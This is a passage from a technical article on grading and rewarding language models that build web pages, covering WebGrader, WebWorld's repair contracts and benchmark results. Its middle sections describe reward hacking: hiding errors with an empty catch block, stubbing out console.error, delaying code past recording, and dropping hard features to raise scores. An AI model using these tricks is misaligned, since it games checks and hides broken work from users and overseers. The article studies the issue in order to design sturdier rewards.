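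Of the 160 planted faults, 19 were visible immediately, and WebGrader caught 18 of them. The other 141 were silent, and it caught 118 (84%). In one example, a page displayed a success message for adding a record, but the table had four rows both before and after the click. WebGrader failed the page because the new row was missing. A fault like this may not throw an exception, so a check limited to the console could easily miss it.

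The paper reports that 99.3% of WebGrader's fault reports were correct, but eight of every nine apps in the test were faulty. With the same detection and false-alarm rates but only 3% of apps faulty, about 34% of its reports would be correct. This estimate is uncertain because the 5% false-alarm rate comes from just 20 working apps, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 24%.

Chen and colleagues also switched off individual parts of the grader. Removing the rules about when to collect evidence did the most harm, with a net loss of seven correct verdicts. Those rules cover several kinds of evidence, and the researchers did not test removing only the console and network events.

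The boundary between Fail and Inconclusive affects what a model learns when the grader supplies its reward. WebGrader leaves inconclusive tests out of the average and calculates

R = 0.7 × 5I + 0.3A

where *I* is the weighted share of the remaining tests that pass, from 0 to 1, and *A* is a score for appearance, from 0 to 5. Consider an app with four equally important functions. Two work, one gives the wrong result, and the button for the last is missing. If the missing button counts as a failure, *I* is 0.5. If it counts as inconclusive, *I* rises to 0.67, and a model could earn more by leaving out difficult features.

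This risk arose during training, when the grader first marked 2,159 of 12,124 tests as inconclusive. The app had caused 1,784 of them, usually because a control or behaviour was missing. Those counted as failures in the reward, and the other 375 were left out of the average.

The researchers used this reward to train Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Its success rate on the 647 WebGen-Bench tasks was 52.0%, compared with 44.1% when trained with the grader's original version. The appearance scores were almost identical. Both versions recorded runtime evidence, so the difference shows the value of better tests and better use of that evidence, but it doesn't isolate the value of logs.

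### New errors as grounds for rejecting a change

A log can also serve as a veto. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, use a model that reads images to suggest repairs to single-file web pages, and a browser to decide which repairs to keep. Each suggestion becomes a contract that states the target, the browser actions that will test it and the existing behaviour that must survive. If *x* is the old page and *x*′ the repaired one, the system accepts the repair when

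T(x) = 0, T(x′) = 1, and p(x′) = 1 for every *p* in *P*

Here *T* is 1 if the page meets the target, and *P* is the list of behaviours that earlier rounds have confirmed. The contract also requires that the repair cause no new fatal errors in the console.

Requiring that a repair cause no new fatal errors is much safer than requiring an empty console, because a missing tab icon or an old error that the repair didn't touch won't block a good repair. But a repair that hides an exception also meets this condition, so the system relies on its other checks to detect that the function still doesn't work.

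To find out whether strict acceptance matters, Wu and colleagues trained copies of a 9-billion-parameter model on examples chosen under five rules. They tested the copies on HTMLBench-400, which has 400 requests and 6,000 automated browser tests. A copy trained on ordinary generated pages passed 34.1% of the tests.

| Rule for accepting training examples | Change in overall score | Browser tests passed |
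|---|---|---|
| No certificate from the browser | +0.4 | 31.0% |
| No check that earlier behaviour survives | +1.5 | 31.9% |
| The image model's opinion | +3.5 | 33.4% |
| A score | +3.6 | 34.0% |
| All the conditions | +4.8 | 40.6% |

Only the full set of conditions produced a model that passed more browser tests than the one trained on ordinary pages. Adding the image model's assessment raised the overall score but did not improve the test results. Each figure comes from one training run, so the small differences between the middle rows mean little. No run removed only the console condition, so it could account for anywhere from none to a large part of the gain.

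### Why an empty console is a poor target

A log is useful evidence about a page partly because the page's author wasn't trying to control it. A reward for an empty console changes that. The model can earn the reward by fixing the error or by stopping the error from reaching the log, and stopping it is usually easier:

```js
function addToCart(mug) {
  try {
    const price = mug.price.toFixed(2);
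    setItems([...items, { name: mug.name, price }]);
  } catch {}
}
```

If the server sends the price as text, as in the earlier example, this handler still adds nothing to the cart, and the console no longer shows which line failed. A page can also replace console.error with a function that does nothing, or delay risky code until the harness has stopped recording.

A simple model shows when suppression pays. Suppose a working task earns *w* and an empty console earns *c*. An honest repair succeeds with probability *r*, which earns both rewards, and otherwise earns nothing. Suppression always empties the console and leaves the task broken, but fools the task judge with probability *d*. The average rewards are

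honest repair: r(w + c)

suppression: c + dw

Take *w* = 1, *r* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.1. If an empty console is worth as much as a working task (*c* = 1), suppression scores 1.1 and honest repair scores 0.8. If it is worth a quarter as much (*c* = 0.25), suppression scores 0.35 and honest repair scores 0.5. The scores are equal at *c* = 0.5. When honest repairs succeed 90% of the time, this break-even value rises to 8, so the incentive to suppress errors is strongest for weak models and difficult bugs.

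No published experiment appears to have trained a model to produce an empty console and then counted the errors it hides. Parris's hypothesis about training, described earlier, predicts that models will also hide errors if they are rewarded for code that seems to work. Better evidence shows that the choice of reward changes how models write code in general. Chi and colleagues trained one model with a reward based on reading code and another with a reward based on records of interaction. The second wrote 35.7% less code, and its build failure rate was 11.5%, compared with 18.7% for the first.

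The way a benchmark combines scores can make a small log entry expensive. WebCompass uses the harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra weight, and replaces a score of 0 with 1 to keep the formula usable. Suppose a checklist has five items worth 10 points each, and one of them is an empty console. A site with a missing tab icon gets full marks for four items and 0 for the console. Its ordinary average is 80%, but its harmonic mean is

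5 / (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 10) ≈ 36%

Lei and colleagues chose this mean so that excellent results on some items couldn't hide complete failure on others. That makes sense when every item is essential, which is a reason to keep harmless log entries off the checklist.

A scoring scheme that penalizes severe failures can also leave milder ones unpenalized. In Chi and colleagues' training runs, a website that didn't build received −4.5, and one that built but didn't render received −3.5. A site that rendered received the trained reward model's score, with no separate deduction for exceptions. If clicking a button caused an exception but the test never clicked it, the exception would not lower the score.

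### Rewards that are harder to cheat

It is safest to use logs to help explain why a task failed and to base the reward on the task itself. Cookie-Bench's scoring guide partly follows this approach, deducting points for a console error only when it comes with an observable malfunction. Suppressing the error therefore doesn't raise the score if the judge still sees the malfunction.

Three versions of the shop show how the possible checks differ. The first has an empty catch block that hides the fault in the cart code. The second works normally but displays made-up mugs when the product request fails. The third works and doesn't hide failures, but its tab icon is missing.

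| Check | Hidden cart fault | Invented mugs | Missing tab icon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty console | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| No new fatal errors | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The mug is in the cart after a click | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| The page admits that a blocked request failed | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The empty-console check gets all three wrong, but the last two checks together get them right, because one catches faults in normal use and the other catches bad fallbacks.

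Both checks take more work than reading a log because they need expected results and extra runs. WebGrader uses a model to define the expected results, and grading 3,200 generated websites took about 35,500 successful model calls, or roughly 11 per site. The model can also get the expected results wrong, and a model in training could learn to exploit those mistakes.

If the reward keeps rising while results on separate tests that play no part in it stay flat, the model has probably learned to satisfy the grader. Chen and colleagues checked for this on 250 tasks from HTMLBench-400, using browser tests that their grader hadn't written. The model trained with the improved grader passed 39.9% of those tests, compared with 33.5% for the model trained with the original version.
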